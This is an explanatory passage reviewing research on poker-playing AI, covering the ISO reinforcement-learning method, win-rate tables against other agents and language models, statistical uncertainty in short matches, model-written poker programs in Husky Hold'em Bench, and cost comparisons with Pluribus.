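Xia and colleagues put different types of player at the same no-limit table to test their training method, Implicit Strategic Optimization (ISO), on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The model first imitates expert play. The researchers then train a second model to estimate each action's long-run value, and use those estimates to reward the first model during reinforcement learning. An action that loses chips now can earn a high reward if it tends to lead to gains later.

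The method also assumes that play moves between a limited number of phases, such as a cautious one and an aggressive one. The agent keeps a separate strategy for each phase. Before acting, it predicts the current phase and uses the matching strategy. Afterwards, it updates only the strategy for the phase that actually occurred, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the strategies for other phases.

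Xia and colleagues derive a limit on the agent's regret, which here means how much worse it does than a player who always knows the phase and uses the best fixed strategy for it:

regret ≤ (m log K)/η + 2L/η + ηV.

Here m is the number of phases, K the number of actions, L the number of wrong predictions, η the learning rate, and V the amount that payoffs vary within a phase. The limit doesn't include the number of changes between phases, so opponents could change style every hand without raising it, provided the agent predicted each change. But the proof assumes that the agent learns the true phase after every round, which poker opponents don't reveal.

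The main experiment covered 10,000 hands with stacks of 100 big blinds. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the imitation-only agent is the small model after its first stage of training:

| Agent | Win rate (bb/100) | Hands won |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | +15.8 | 22% |
| PPO | +5.6 | 25% |
| Imitation only | +3.1 | 18% |
| CFR | +1.2 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.4 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −6.8 | 13% |
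| GPT-4o | −8.2 | 14% |

PPO won the most hands but not the most chips. The CFR agent made only a small profit. Xia and colleagues attribute this to equilibrium-style play being less effective against a mixture of weaker opponents, which is plausible because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit opponents.

The ranking is uncertain. If the standard deviation is 8.8 big blinds per hand, as in Pluribus's match, each win rate has a standard error of about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, and ISO's lead over PPO is less than one standard error of the difference.

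Some of the published figures also conflict. In a breakdown by pot size, ISO's average profit is between 0.01 and 0.06 big blinds per hand in each of four groups of pots, so its average over all hands can't exceed 0.06, or 6 bb/100. Yet the main result is 15.8 bb/100. The paper also lists GPT-4o's exploitability as 12.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although it lost 82 thousandths per hand in play. The exploitability column therefore can't show the most that opponents could win from an agent.

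A separate test changed ISO's five opponents:

| Opponents | ISO's win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Five PPO agents | +18.6 |
| Three PPO, two imitation-only | +16.2 |
| One GPT-4o, two PPO, two imitation-only | +14.1 |
| Two CFR, three PPO | +12.4 |
| Five copies of ISO | +1.5 |

Identical agents that share the seats equally must average zero, so the +1.5 in the last row is probably luck. The other differences are also within the likely error, but they illustrate a problem with mixed tables. A win rate there measures how an agent did against those particular opponents, and adding a new type of player can change everyone's score.

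### A hundred hands against Slumbot

Xia and colleagues also had nine language models play 100 hands each against Slumbot. They report two measures of the results, which rank the models differently. In the "vs. Slumbot" column, the small Qwen3-1.7B comes first with +279 bb/100 and GPT-5 comes seventh with +12. In the column of average returns, Qwen3-1.7B loses 352 bb/100 and GPT-5 loses 73.

Luck can produce differences of this size. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95% margin after 100 hands is about ±255 bb/100. GPT-5's loss of 73 bb/100 is therefore compatible with a very large advantage over Slumbot or with play far worse than folding every hand.

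The harness also distorts the results by checking or calling on the model's behalf when it can't read an action from the reply or the reply is longer than 4,096 tokens. This happened in 125 of the 232 decisions recorded for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and a longer match would not correct it.

### Programs written by language models

Husky Hold'em Bench (Kumar et al., 2025) has a language model write a poker program rather than play itself. The program then plays other models' programs at six-player tables. The model has five rounds to improve its code using feedback on its performance. The project's description of its software, *huskyholdem bench*, defines success as the money a program wins overall.

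Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first over several trials. The leading models generally wrote balanced or aggressive programs, while lower-ranked models wrote more defensive ones.

Asking a model to write a poker-playing program tests software engineering and planning as much as poker. The model has to decide in advance how its program will handle situations it can't foresee, and it can't reconsider during a hand. But the program can calculate odds exactly and read its cards correctly every time if the code has no errors. A model that plays badly when it chooses each action itself might therefore write a strong program. Code alone can match a language model's play, since PokerSkill's rules did as well without a language model as GPT-5.5 did with a plain prompt.

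Writing a good program may not require much knowledge of poker. Sreedhar (2026), in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*, describes a contest in which students had 60 minutes to build a program for an unfamiliar version of poker and could use AI tools to write the code. The programs then played 10,000 simulated games. One competitor said it was possible to do well without knowing how to play the game. The better teams had done most of their research beforehand and studied why their programs lost, so good results probably depended a lot on preparation and testing.

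### Cost and time

Once its strategy exists, a specialised program plays far more cheaply than a leading language model. Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's basic strategy in eight days on a 64-core server. During play it ran on two processors and took about 20 seconds for a whole hand against copies of itself, roughly half the time professionals need. The table compares this with the language models' matches against GTO Wizard AI. The figure for Pluribus is an estimate from the 2019 cloud price that the researchers used:

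| Player | Game | Cost per hand | Time per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus, all six seats | Six players | About 0.2 cents | 20 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two players | 1.4 cents | 14 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two players | 6.5 cents | 40 seconds |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | Two players | 21 cents | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | Two players | 38 cents | 7.6 minutes |
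| One professional in the Pluribus match | Six players | $1 on average | About 40 seconds |

Preparation is harder to compare. Li and colleagues contrast PokerSkill, which needs no poker training, with Libratus, which used more than 15 million core-hours. But Pluribus needed only 12,400 core-hours, so strong specialised programs don't always require enormous computing power. PokerSkill also relies on a language model that others trained at great expense, and on rules by experts who have studied poker for years. A fair comparison would divide the model's training cost among all its uses, but no poker study attempts this.

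The cost of playing matters more for a researcher who already has access to a language model. The $144 that would have paid for Pluribus's basic strategy buys about 376 hands from GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning. Even after correction for luck, a sample of that size gives the model's win rate against GTO Wizard AI only to within about 26 bb/100.
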